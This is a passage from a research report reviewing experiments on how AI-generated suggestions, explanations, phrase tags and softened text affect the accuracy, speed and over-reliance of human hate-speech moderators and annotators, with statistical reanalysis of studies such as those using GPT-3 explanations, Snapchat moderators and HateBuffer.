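Workers took longer with suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without any, 66 when the themes were already highlighted, 78 or 79 with GPT-4's lists and 91 with Llama's. Part of the delay may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed basic comprehension checks about as often as workers without them.

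#### Testing a model against people it has influenced

Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against each group's labels. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's corresponding scores were 0.44 and 0.79. A platform that scored its model against moderators' assisted decisions could similarly overstate the model's performance.

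Hate-speech datasets can have this problem too. For *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a collection of captioned images, some of which are hateful, or harmless, only because of how the caption and image combine. Their labellers saw a model's labels and reasons for the caption and the image separately, then judged the pair. The hints probably made a hard task easier, but a related model could later score well partly because the first model had influenced the reference labels. The *WhoSaidIt* researchers avoided this by showing people the model's output only after they had given their first answer.

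### Why one moderator can gain while a panel loses

Counting majorities makes the shift in the study look larger than the change in individual choices. If five people choose independently and each has a 45% chance of choosing a suggested theme, a majority chooses it 41% of the time. If each person's chance rises to 70%, a majority chooses it 84% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies wherever several moderators read each comment, as in the queue Tonneau and colleagues simulated. In the worked example, annotations raised moderators' accuracy from 80% to 90% when the model was right and lowered it from 55% to 30% when it was wrong. The next table adds a panel of three moderators who decide by majority.

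| | One moderator | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 75% | 83% |
| With annotations | 78% | 82% |

The annotations raise a single moderator's accuracy by three points but lower the panel's by one. Panels are useful because people make different mistakes, but seeing the same verdict leads them to make the same ones. On the comments the model got wrong, the panel's accuracy falls from 57% to 22% with the annotations.

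This calculation assumes that, within each group of comments, every comment is equally hard and the three moderators err independently. Real moderators share many blind spots, so even without the display, a real panel would gain less over one person. Even so, a display that makes panel decisions worse could pass a test with single moderators.

### What makes people check a suggestion

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues varied the conditions under which people checked an AI's work. Each of the 2,784 participants checked emissions figures in ten company tables, rather than judging hate speech. The AI's first three suggestions were all correct for some groups and all wrong for others, and the results include only the other seven.

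Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the other half only had to reject it. The first group rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' other characteristics. A moderation tool that requires a written justification only when moderators overrule the model would create a similar incentive to agree.

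Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start had no measurable effect on how people treated the rest. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no measurable effect either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that incentives did have an effect. Without a reward for accuracy, people who could consult an AI answered more questions than people who couldn't, got fewer right and felt more confident. When they were rewarded for accuracy, they consulted the AI less and answered more accurately. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* couldn't avoid seeing the suggestion, which may be why the bonus made no measurable difference.

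Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic details did. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of the wrong suggestions but also rejected more of the right ones. They were still more accurate overall, but four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, so scepticism helped accuracy more than it would with a reliable model. The survey covered fewer than half of the participants.

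People spent 54 seconds on tables with a wrong suggestion and 55 on tables with a right one, so they apparently didn't slow down when the suggestion was wrong. Because the experiment had no group without suggestions, it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers or whether they saved time. It also didn't measure people's confidence in each answer.

### Whether people accept more suggestions over time

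A moderator who sees good suggestions all day might gradually stop checking them. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021; not the Beck cited elsewhere in this report), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, looked for this among 21 students. The students labelled tweets about pandemic measures as unrelated, neutral comment, support or opposition. Seven worked unaided, seven saw suggestions from a fixed model, and seven saw suggestions from a model that learned from their own labels in the second round. The model was a German version of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

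Students' acceptance of suggestions hardly changed between the two rounds of 100 tweets, going from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the learning one. They also corrected many suggestions. With the fixed model, for example, they changed 99 from "comment" to "unrelated" and 101 from "support" to "unrelated" or "comment". The researchers concluded that the students had stayed critical.

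A steady acceptance rate is weak evidence of that, because it doesn't show which suggestions the students accepted. The new tweets had no expert labels, so nobody could count how many wrong suggestions they accepted. Two rounds are also short compared with months of moderation work. The researchers had removed one student who spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost everything. That was reasonable for building a dataset, but it removed the clearest case of over-reliance from the results.

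The two groups of students who saw suggestions were 91% and 83% accurate, compared with 71% for the unaided group. The researchers measured this on 60 tweets from the same expert-labelled set they had used to develop the model. The fixed model's suggestions were right on 97% of those tweets, but its accuracy on tweets held back from training was only 68%. The test therefore included about two wrong suggestions, far too few to show what happens when the model is wrong.

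### Arguing that a tweet is hateful, or that it isn't

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested written reasons on hate speech. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, a public dataset in which three people had labelled each post. The tweets fell into four groups of 25, in which none, one, two or all three of the people had chosen "hateful", so half of the tweets were hateful by majority vote.

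The researchers then used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to generate two arguments for every tweet, one that it was hateful and one that it was not. One of the two therefore always contradicted the dataset's label. Each argument had a short version and a longer one that reasoned step by step. The researchers also asked GPT-3 for the background to each tweet, without telling it to take a side.

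The survey had three rounds, each with different people. In the first, participants saw only the tweet and rated its hatefulness from 1 to 5. In the second, they saw the tweet with one argument and rated both the tweet and qualities of the argument, such as fluency and persuasiveness. In the third, they saw either both arguments side by side or the background. That makes eight displays, and three people rated each of the 100 tweets in each display. This comes to 2,400 ratings, which equals the number of participants, so each person apparently judged a single tweet.

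#### Where the 20% comes from

The paper's best-known finding is that GPT-3's explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. The researchers counted ratings of 1 or 2 as "not hateful" and 4 or 5 as "hateful", then took the majority verdict of the three raters. They called a tweet misclassified if the majority verdict with an explanation differed from the one in the first round.

In one tweet, a user told readers to ban Nazis before worrying about that user's own tweets. Three people who saw only the tweet rated it 2, 2 and 4, so its first-round label was "not hateful". Three others, who had also read a short argument that it was hateful, rated it 4, 1 and 4. This flipped the label, so the tweet counted as misclassified. With a step-by-step version of the argument, the ratings were 3, 4 and 1, which have no majority, and the paper gives no rule for such cases.

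"Misclassified" here means that the rating differed from the first round, not that it was wrong by the dataset's labels. If the first three raters misjudged a tweet and the next three got it right, that would also count as misleading. This probably happened fairly often, because people who saw the tweets alone gave the non-hateful ones an average of 3.16, slightly above the middle of the scale.

#### How much could be ordinary disagreement

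Three new raters can reach a different majority without having read any explanation. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen person calls a given tweet hateful. The chance that a majority of three does so is

$$P = 3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

and two separate groups of three reach different majorities with probability $2P(1-P)$. If 95% of people would call the tweet hateful, the two groups differ only about 1% of the time. If two-thirds would, they differ 38% of the time.

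Wang and colleagues chose half of their tweets because the original three labellers had split two to one. If people also split two to one on those 50 tweets, and 95% of them agree on the other 50, two groups who saw only the tweets would label about 20% of the set differently. The real splits are unknown, but ordinary disagreement could account for the entire headline figure. Having another 300 people rate the tweets alone would have shown how much of the figure came from such disagreement.

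#### The average ratings are better evidence

Random disagreement should push ratings up about as often as down, so consistent movement towards the argument's side is more convincing evidence that the argument influenced people. The next table gives the average ratings. The gap is the difference between the averages for hateful and non-hateful tweets, and a wider gap means people told the two kinds apart more clearly.

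| What participants saw | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Short argument: hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 | 0.30 |
| Short argument: not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 | 0.84 |
| Short arguments for both sides | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.83 |
| Step-by-step argument: hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 | 1.14 |
| Step-by-step argument: not hateful | 2.69 | 3.81 | 1.12 |
| Step-by-step arguments for both sides | 3.13 | 4.11 | 0.98 |
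| Background only | 2.82 | 4.05 | 1.23 |

In seven of eight comparisons with the bare tweets, adding a one-sided argument moved ratings towards that argument. Five of those shifts were statistically significant, ranging from 0.39 to 0.48 points on the five-point scale. GPT-3's arguments clearly influenced people, although the 20% is a poor measure of how many decisions they changed.

People weren't good judges of what had influenced them. They rated the short arguments that hateful tweets were harmless at only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, the lowest score for any one-sided argument. Those arguments still lowered the tweets' ratings by 0.39 points. The step-by-step versions scored higher, at 2.79, but lowered the tweets' ratings by only 0.15 points, which could be due to chance.

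The table also allows a rough estimate of what would happen if the model chose which side to argue and was usually right. With short arguments that always matched the dataset's label, the hateful tweets would average 3.94 and the others 2.73, a gap of 1.21. With short arguments that were always wrong, the gap would disappear. People would do better with short arguments than with the tweets alone if the model were right more than about 68% of the time. For step-by-step arguments, that threshold is only 21%.

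Each average comes from about 150 ratings, too few to estimate either threshold precisely, and a real moderator has to make a decision rather than give a score. The calculation also assumes that people would react the same way to a model they knew was reliable. Still, the ratings suggest that the harm from explanations depends heavily on how often they support the wrong verdict, and they don't show that explanations only mislead.

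#### Showing both arguments

When participants saw both arguments, the average ratings stayed close to those for tweets shown without arguments, so Wang and colleagues recommend showing both. Many labels still changed when the two arguments were short. Because the averages changed little, ordinary disagreement between raters is a likely cause, and it must also have affected the results for participants who saw only one argument.

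The step-by-step pair produced fewer changed labels, but it averaged 173 words, and some people on phones had to scroll to see it all. Of the 300 people who received it, 69 rated the tweet without scrolling to the end. When the researchers left those people out, the number of changed labels fell further. The researchers suggest that some readers had seen only the first argument, which said that the tweet was hateful. But excluding 69 ratings leaves an average of 2.3 per tweet, which makes the majority label even less stable than it was with three. The people who scrolled may also have been more careful.

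Length would matter even more to a professional moderator, who has 36 seconds for each tweet when reviewing 100 an hour. At 240 words a minute, 173 words take 43 seconds to read, which is over that limit. The short pair averaged 75 words, which take about 19 seconds.

The two-sided display may also work by cancelling the model's influence altogether. In this study, it kept wrong arguments from swaying people but lost most of the potential benefit of right ones. With the short pair, the gap between hateful and non-hateful tweets was 0.83, almost the same as with no explanation. A platform with a poor model might accept that loss, but it could get much the same result more easily by showing no explanation.

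### When convincing reasons support a wrong answer

A fact-checking study provides a more realistic test because the model gave its own answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers each judged 20 difficult claims. The 16 who saw explanations from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the 16 who saw only the claims.

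| | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| With ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

By the break-even formula, the explanations help overall if ChatGPT is right on more than 35% of claims. It was right on 78%, so they helped a good deal. But ChatGPT alone did better than the people it was assisting, who were right on 74%. The same happened with moderation in *BiasX*, where many people gave up a correct reading after seeing a wrong explanation.

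People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones. Several said the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they were no more accurate than people who read search results instead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a more favourable result for two-sided arguments on science exam questions.

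Participants saw the answer and the reasons together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explanations separately, in an experiment with 308 people answering factual questions. Adding an explanation to a model's answer made people rely on the answer more, whether or not it was correct. They relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model gave sources.

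In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful after seeing an AI's opinion. With a low-accuracy model, they disagreed more when it called a statement deceptive than when it called one truthful, and they disagreed most with its most confident accusations. "Hateful, 95%" is also an accusation, so moderators might resist it more than "acceptable, 95%". The ratings Wang and colleagues collected show no sign of this, since arguments for "hateful" shifted people's ratings about as much as arguments against it.

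### Why better models cut both ways

Current models would avoid some of the mistakes that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 made, so moderators who follow a current model will be right more often. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model's labels matched human ones on 86.4% of a hate-speech test set. Of the mismatches, 748 were texts that the model labeled hateful and people labeled acceptable, and 270 were the reverse. Some of the mismatches may be mistakes in the human labels. If moderators followed such a model without checking, most of the resulting mistakes would be wrongful removals.

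A more accurate model can easily reduce total harm even if moderators defer to it more. In the worked example, moderators follow 14 of the model's 20 wrong verdicts. If a new model makes 10 errors in 100 comments, moderators can't follow more than 10 wrong verdicts, even if they stop checking. But moderators who defer more may contribute very little, and a platform that relies on them to catch errors would lose that safeguard.

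The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 that people can spot only if they understand the rules. At the catch rates in *Bias in the Loop*, 82% and 31%, people would miss about 9 of the obvious errors and 34 or 35 of the others. A better model that made none of the obvious errors would make half as many errors overall, but people would still miss 34 or 35, so the number missed would fall by only about a fifth. Over-reliance, the share of the model's errors that people miss, would rise from 44% to 69% even if people were just as careful as before.

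More fluent writing could have a similar effect. Contradictions in an explanation help people spot a wrong answer, so a model that writes more consistently removes that warning when it is wrong. These arguments about obvious errors and fluency are extrapolated from other tasks. None of these studies compared weaker and stronger explainers on hateful comments while measuring how many wrong verdicts people followed.

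Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* directly tests how the accuracy of a machine's advice affects people's effort, though in recruitment rather than moderation. It starts from a simple model of a person who can either accept the advice or spend effort $C$ to find the right answer. The person makes the effort only when the advice leaves enough doubt, meaning that the chance that a candidate is good lies between $C$ and $1-C$.

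In a simplified version for moderation, careful reading always gives the right answer, and moderators find it worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, they read every comment carefully and make no mistakes. If it is right 92% of the time, they accept every verdict and are wrong on 8% of comments, so the more accurate model leads to worse decisions. At 99%, they still don't read carefully, but only 1% of their decisions are wrong.

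To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick candidates with strong mathematical skills from 44 applications each. The first 12 applications were practice, and the other 32 counted. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others had AI advice that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate their advice was.

Recruiters whose AI advice was 85% accurate followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those whose advice was 75% accurate. They also did slightly worse, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, not on the share of correct decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and those with perfect advice did best. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the less accurate advice, because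 they were more willing to depart from it and skilled enough to improve on it.

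## What changes when the moderators are professionals

Most of the experiments described so far recruited crowd workers or students, who learned the rules shortly before applying them. Professional moderators already know the policy, so they have less to learn from an annotation. To test whether annotations still help them, Calabrese and colleagues recruited 25 moderators who worked for Snapchat. None was a new hire, and all had experience with abusive language and text-only posts.

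### The Snapchat experiment

Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. In the first setting, they saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw the post with phrases tagged by their role in the violation. For the comment about the Ruritanian neighbours, the second setting might add a rule banning insults based on nationality. The third might tag "Ruritanians" as the target and "Sly lot" as the intent, in this case derogation.

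The posts came from PLEAD, a public dataset in which people had already tagged the relevant phrases. In each setting, 640 of the 800 posts were hateful and had correct explanations. The other 160 had planted errors, with 80 on acceptable posts and 80 on hateful ones. The simulated tool's verdicts were correct on 90% of posts and its explanations on 80%.

The researchers used these hand-checked explanations because the best published model for producing such tags had an F1 score of only about 0.53. With a tool that poor, they couldn't have measured how much correct tags help. Their results therefore show what a tagger far better than those of 2024 could do. Current language models would probably come closer, but a platform would have to check this on its own posts.

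The researchers rotated the blocks of posts and the order of the displays, so eight moderators started with plain posts, eight with the general rules and nine with the tags. They gave the moderators no training for the task and told them to judge the post, not the explanation. The moderators knew they were being timed, which may have made them work faster than usual in all three settings.

### Tags saved time, but general rules did not

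The average changes in the table come from the researchers' mixed-effects model, which adjusts for each moderator's usual speed and for post length.

| | General rule | Tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Standard error | 0.32 s | 0.32 s |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 (20%) | 9 (36%) |
| No significant change | 13 (52%) | 13 (52%) |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 (28%) | 3 (12%) |

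The tags saved moderators about 1.3 seconds a post, or 7.4% of their 18.14-second average. Based on the standard error, the plausible range is about 0.7 to 2 seconds. If the tags had no effect, a result this strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The estimated saving from the general rules is almost exactly zero.

The range is probably too narrow for moderators in general. The model assumes that tags change everyone's time by the same amount, but the individual results suggest otherwise. If tags were equally likely to slow a moderator down or speed one up, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time. This calculation is crude because it ignores the size of each change and the 13 moderators whose times didn't change significantly. But it shows that the range is narrow because of the tens of thousands of timed decisions, not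 the number of moderators.

#### Practice explains many of the individual differences

All three moderators who slowed down were among the nine who started with the tags. Of the other six in that group, two still became faster and four showed no significant change.

Calabrese and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between the round in which a moderator saw the tags and the effect on their speed, scored as −1 for slower, 0 for no change and 1 for faster. Given the other published counts, that figure is only possible if nine moderators saw the tags second, with no significant change in speed, and seven saw them last and all became faster.

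The 36% is a poor estimate of how many moderators benefit from tags, because those seven had already practised on 1,600 posts. Practice is less likely to explain the average saving, since more moderators saw the tags first than last. Alternatively, tags may help only once moderators are used to the material. Twelve of the 25 said the posts differed from their usual work, with unfamiliar slang, abbreviations and topics.

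For the general rules, the correlation with order was weaker, at 0.41. The moderators who slowed down with these rules had seen them either first or last, so practice alone can't explain the slowdown.

#### What the saving is worth in a working day

Participants in the experiment reviewed a post every 18 seconds, or almost 200 an hour, which is about twice the pace that Tonneau and colleagues assumed for their simulated Twitter queue. If tags save 1.34 seconds on each of the 800 tweets a moderator reviews in an eight-hour day, the moderator gains about 18 minutes, or 3.7% of the day. The simulation required 21,700 moderators to prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets, and that number would fall by about 800. If tags instead saved 7.4% of the time spent on each tweet at any pace, it would fall by about 1,600.

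Both estimates assume tags as accurate as the ones in the experiment. Whether a platform would gain anything also depends on the cost of running the tagger, which could be small if the tagger already selects posts for review.

Tags and explanations have usually slowed crowd workers. In Carvallo and colleagues' experiment, intent tags added about six seconds per post, and the explanations in *BiasX* added more than four. Those participants had to learn what each annotation meant, whereas a Snapchat moderator who knows the policy could probably match a tag such as "dehumanising comparison" to a rule immediately. The tasks and posts also differed, so it isn't certain that expertise explains the contrast with professionals.

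### Did faster decisions mean more mistakes?

Neither display significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, overall or on the two groups of posts with planted errors. However, the errors on hateful posts are a weak test of over-reliance, because the false explanations still described a violation. In one post, the writer called Muslim countries "full of terrorists", but the tag named the writer's transgender boyfriend as the target. A moderator who believed the tags would still have removed the post, which was the correct decision.

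The 80 acceptable posts are a real test, because anyone who followed those explanations would have removed a post that should stay up. With 25 moderators, they provide 2,000 decisions in each setting. If $p$ is the usual accuracy on these posts and $n$ the number of decisions, the smallest change that the comparison would detect 80% of the time is about

$$\delta = 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{n}}.$$

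At 85% accuracy, the smallest detectable change is about 3 points. But the formula treats the decisions as independent, even though each moderator made 80 of them in each setting. Differences in moderators' general strictness largely cancel out because the same people worked in all three settings, but differences in how they respond to tags don't. If the effect of tags on accuracy varied between moderators by 10 points, the smallest detectable change would rise to about 6 points.

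The experiment could therefore have missed a modest increase in wrongful removals, but probably not an effect as large as those found in some studies of other tasks. When ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, fact-checkers' accuracy was 14 points lower than without them, and highlights on wrong answers lowered students' accuracy by 17 points. The professional moderators seem to have resisted false tags better than the fact-checkers and students resisted these errors.

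Expertise may not be the only reason the false tags didn't mislead moderators more. In all three settings, the screen introduced the post as already reported and potentially harmful, so even the plain display gave moderators a hint that it broke the rules. If that hint made them stricter, the false tags could mislead them less. The effect could be larger on a platform that shows unreported posts without such a message.

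The reference labels came from crowd workers, which adds more uncertainty. If one label in ten were wrong at random, a true five-point change in accuracy would appear as a four-point change. Without explanations, individual moderators scored between 73% and 92%, and the lowest scorers may have missed a lot of hate speech or disagreed with the labels.

Using moderators' own decisions as the reference would not fully solve this, because working moderators disagree too. *The Gray Area* (2026) compares disputed and undisputed decisions in five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses a stricter standard, taking its reference labels from highly trained specialists and scoring ordinary reviewers against them. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) rank the people who write the policy as the most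 reliable, followed by the specialists, the experienced reviewers who oversee quality, and the large teams of ordinary reviewers.

### When professionals ignore a tool

After the experiment, the 25 moderators answered a short survey about the two kinds of explanation.

| | General rule | Tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Used it consistently | 2 (8%) | 15 (60%) |
| Looked at it only when in doubt | 20 (80%) | 8 (32%) |
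| Ignored it | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Preferred it | 2 (8%) | 21 (84%) |

The remaining two moderators had no preference. In the survey, most moderators said they read the general rules only for difficult posts, which helps explain why the rules saved no time. A new hire who is still learning the policy might read them more often and benefit more.

Some moderators said the tags were inaccurate, and some said they still had to read the whole post to understand the tagged words. They advised using the tags as a guide while reading the rest for context. If they followed that advice, it could explain both the small time saving and the lack of a clear loss in accuracy. But the survey relies on self-reports, and one of the three moderators who slowed down with tags reported ignoring the tags.

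Tags may also not help with the moderators' main difficulties. When asked what makes them unsure in their normal work, the moderators named slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context. A "derogation" tag doesn't explain an unfamiliar insult. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding a written explanation for complex posts, which they expect to improve accuracy but not speed.

*Venire* (2024) describes similar habits among six volunteer Reddit moderators. They thought aloud while using a tool that predicted how each member of their team would vote on a comment. They were applying another community's rule against rudeness, and the tool's model was right about 75% of the time. Three said they wouldn't look at the predictions when they were confident, and two tried to decide before looking. One said that when they were unsure and the model seemed certain, they would "probably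 just go with what the model predicts".

A moderator with that habit would follow the model mainly on the hardest comments. Overall agreement with the model could then look harmless even if moderators relied on it too much for the few comments where a second opinion matters most. An experiment could check this by asking moderators how sure they are before showing them the annotation, then measuring over-reliance separately for confident and unsure answers.

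Five of the six moderators in that study would also consider asking colleagues to vote when a model's prediction differed from their own judgment, so a disagreement could lead to a second human opinion rather than a changed answer. Four said the predictions helped them learn how the community applied its rules, which again suggests that people new to a policy have more to gain from annotations than experienced moderators do.

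### What training changes

Training affects both how well people recognise abuse and where they set the threshold for removal. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared the decisions of paid, trained moderators with those of 863 registered users on ten comments from the web portal AOL. The moderators had blocked five of the ten, but users would have left up about two-thirds on average. Users agreed with the moderators on only 54% of decisions (a kappa of 0.09), barely better than chance.

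Many users disagreed about the penalty rather than the abuse. In 35% of their decisions to leave a comment up, they said it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. Users were saying what they thought should happen to the comment, whereas the moderators were enforcing a policy, so the gap reflects different questions as well as different skills. Only two of the comments were hate speech. The platform's AI system and the moderators disagreed on both, but only one moderator ruled on each comment.

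Professional moderators won't always be stricter than the public. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) raises the concern that moderators may set a high bar for calling something abusive because they focus on whether to remove it. Whether they are stricter or more lenient than the public probably depends on the policy they enforce. An annotation that makes crowd workers stricter may therefore move their judgements closer to one platform's policy and further from another's.

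Training also affects whether a person can add anything to the model's verdict. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone mainly when people alone were better than the AI. In OpenAI's 2023 test, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI promotes GPT-4 as a way to reduce burden*, GPT-4 moderated better than people with minimal training but worse than highly trained moderators. Models have improved greatly since then, but at Pinterest, Tian and colleagues found in 2026 that language models matched only a single non-expert reviewer on adult content, not the specialists. If hate speech is similar, non-expert reviewers may add little to a current model's verdict, while specialists could still correct it.

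### Other evidence from working moderators

The Snapchat experiment appears to be the only published controlled test of hate-speech annotations on moderators whose employment is clearly documented. Other studies are less relevant than they may look. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023) mentions content moderators in its subtitle, but its experiment simulated their work online. The participants in the study by Carvallo and colleagues were probably crowd workers, as were the participants in the study that found GPT-3's explanations led people to misjudge about 20% of tweets.

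Even the Snapchat study covers only one company and one language. At the average speed, each moderator spent less than four hours on the tagged posts, too little time to show whether people check less carefully after months of using a reliable tool.

The largest body of evidence from real moderation comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers check one another's edits. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied a tool that marks possibly damaging edits with coloured dots. They analysed edits to 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. The edits included vandalism and honest mistakes, so the results apply to hate speech only indirectly.

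The tool showed a flag only if a model's score for an edit passed a fixed threshold. The researchers compared edits that scored just below and just above each threshold, which were almost equally suspicious but had different flags. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, estimates the flag's effect without an experiment.

| Flag | Undone just below the threshold | Undone just above it |
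|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | about 6% | about 17% |
| Likely damaging | about 25% | about 47% |
| Very likely damaging | about 73% | about 80% |

These effects are far larger than any change in accuracy in the Snapchat study, but they don't show that the flags biased people's judgement. Editors can use the flags to choose what to check, so many of the extra removals may be damaging edits that nobody would otherwise have looked at. The effect would probably be smaller for moderators with a fixed queue, because they have to judge every post, flagged or not.

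The flags also changed whose edits people removed. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, editors on English Wikipedia undid 33.5% of edits by people without an account but only 15.5% of edits by account holders. Just above it, the figures were 50.2% and 44.5%. The flag seems to have drawn attention to bad edits by people moderators usually trust. But among account holders, the lowest flag increased removals more for those without a profile page, a sign of a newcomer, than for those with one.

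TeBlunthuis and colleagues looked for wrongful removals by counting cases in which a third editor restored the edit. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the share of removals reversed this way for people without accounts fell from 3.08% without the flag to 2.81% with it. The researchers take this as a sign that flags reduce the false-positive rate, but that rate would be a share of acceptable edits, and their figure is a share of removals. Of every 1,000 edits by people without accounts at this threshold, about 10 were removed and then restored without the flag, and about 14 with it. Wrongful removals may therefore have increased even though the average removal became slightly more reliable. The third editors may also have seen the flag, which could have made them less willing to restore the edit.

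## Softening or hiding the text and letting moderators reveal it

Reading hate speech all day can harm moderators' mental health, so some researchers have hidden the target of a comment or toned down its abuse. Unlike highlights, tags and verdicts, these edits change the comment's words. They can also affect decisions, because they remove some of the evidence a moderator needs. Moderators who can reveal the original may change their minds when they see it.

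### How the HateBuffer experiment worked

The main experiment on this approach is *HateBuffer*, which tested a tool of the same name. The researchers recruited 80 Korean speakers through their institution's online communities and by emailing moderators of community pages on the Korean site Naver. The participants' average age was 24, and 11 had experience as moderators. Each participant played a moderator for a fictional news site, decided whether to delete or keep each of 100 comments, and rated how hateful each one was from 1 to 5.

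*HateBuffer* used 50 hateful and 50 acceptable comments from *K-HATERS* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset of about 192,000 Korean news comments rated by how offensive each one was to its target. The researchers chose comments that made sense without the news article and checked that the labels were right. The topics included politics and occupations as well as gender and region, so some comments that counted as hateful might not break Meta's hateful-conduct rules, which don't list politics or jobs as protected characteristics.

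The study had four groups of 20 people. The table shows how each group might have seen the comment about the Ruritanian neighbours. Italics stand for a grey highlight on the target, and bold stands for underlining on the offensive words.

| Group | What the participant would see |
|---|---|
| Comparison | *Ruritanians* have moved in next door, so count your spoons. **Sly** lot. |
| Hidden target | ▇▇▇▇▇ have moved in next door, so count your spoons. **Sly** lot. |
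| Softened wording | *Ruritanians* have moved in next door, so count your spoons. **Rather canny** lot. |
| Reveal | ▇▇▇▇▇ have moved in next door, so count your spoons. **Rather canny** lot. (Clicking either mark shows the original words.) |

The tool rewrites only the words someone has marked as offensive. If nobody had marked "count your spoons", the tool would leave it unchanged, and a reader who couldn't see who had moved in might think it was a warning about burglars.

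To soften the text, the researchers asked GPT-4o for ten euphemistic versions of each comment. They discarded any that scored too low on similarity in meaning to the original, then picked three of the rest by hand. Participants could switch between the three. In the paper's example, translated from Korean, a comment blamed women for the country's "downfall", and the softened version blamed them for its "embarrassing moment".

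The researchers also marked ordinary nouns and keywords in acceptable comments, then hid or reworded them in the same way, so participants couldn't succeed by deleting every marked comment. Those who saw the original wording could still judge a comment by its marked words alone, because an underlined insult is easy to tell from an underlined ordinary word. Softening the insults made this shortcut harder to use.

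### Similar accuracy, but more deletions

| Group | Accuracy | Recall | Implied false-positive rate | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 18.1 |
| Hidden target | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 18.1 |
| Softened wording | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 26.1 |
| Reveal | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 25.2 |

The paper reports accuracy and recall but not the false-positive rate. Half of the comments were hateful, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of acceptable comments that people kept. It follows that

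$$\text{false-positive rate} = 1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

Because the published averages are rounded, each result could be off by about 1.5 percentage points.

The researchers describe recall as slightly higher in the two groups with softened wording, but the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. Recall varied widely from person to person. In the comparison group, one person deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%. With that much variation, the usual sample-size formula implies that a study with 20 people per group could reliably detect only a recall gap of about 0.24 or more. Detecting a true gap of 0.09, the difference between the reveal and comparison groups, would take more than 140 people per group.

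The reassuring result on accuracy is just as uncertain. When targets were hidden, people were four points less accurate than the comparison group. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 4, so a platform couldn't conclude that hiding targets is harmless.

The reveal group deleted nine percentage points more of the hateful comments than the comparison group, but also about nine points more of the acceptable ones. So the differences in the table, if they are real, don't show that revealing the text improved people's judgement. In signal detection terms, the reveal group had a lower threshold for deleting a comment (about 1.1, compared with 1.8). Its sensitivity ($d'$) was also lower, at about 1.7 compared with 2.1, so revealing the text may even have made people slightly worse at telling hateful comments from acceptable ones. These figures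 are rough, because calculating $d'$ from a group's average rates understates it when some members are much stricter than others.

The extra deletions would matter more in a real queue. If 100 of 2,200 comments were hateful, moderators would remove 62 hateful comments and 84 acceptable ones at the comparison group's rates. At the reveal group's rates, they would remove 71 hateful comments and 273 acceptable ones. That is nine more correct removals and 189 more wrongful ones. However, moderators who rarely saw hate speech might set a different threshold.

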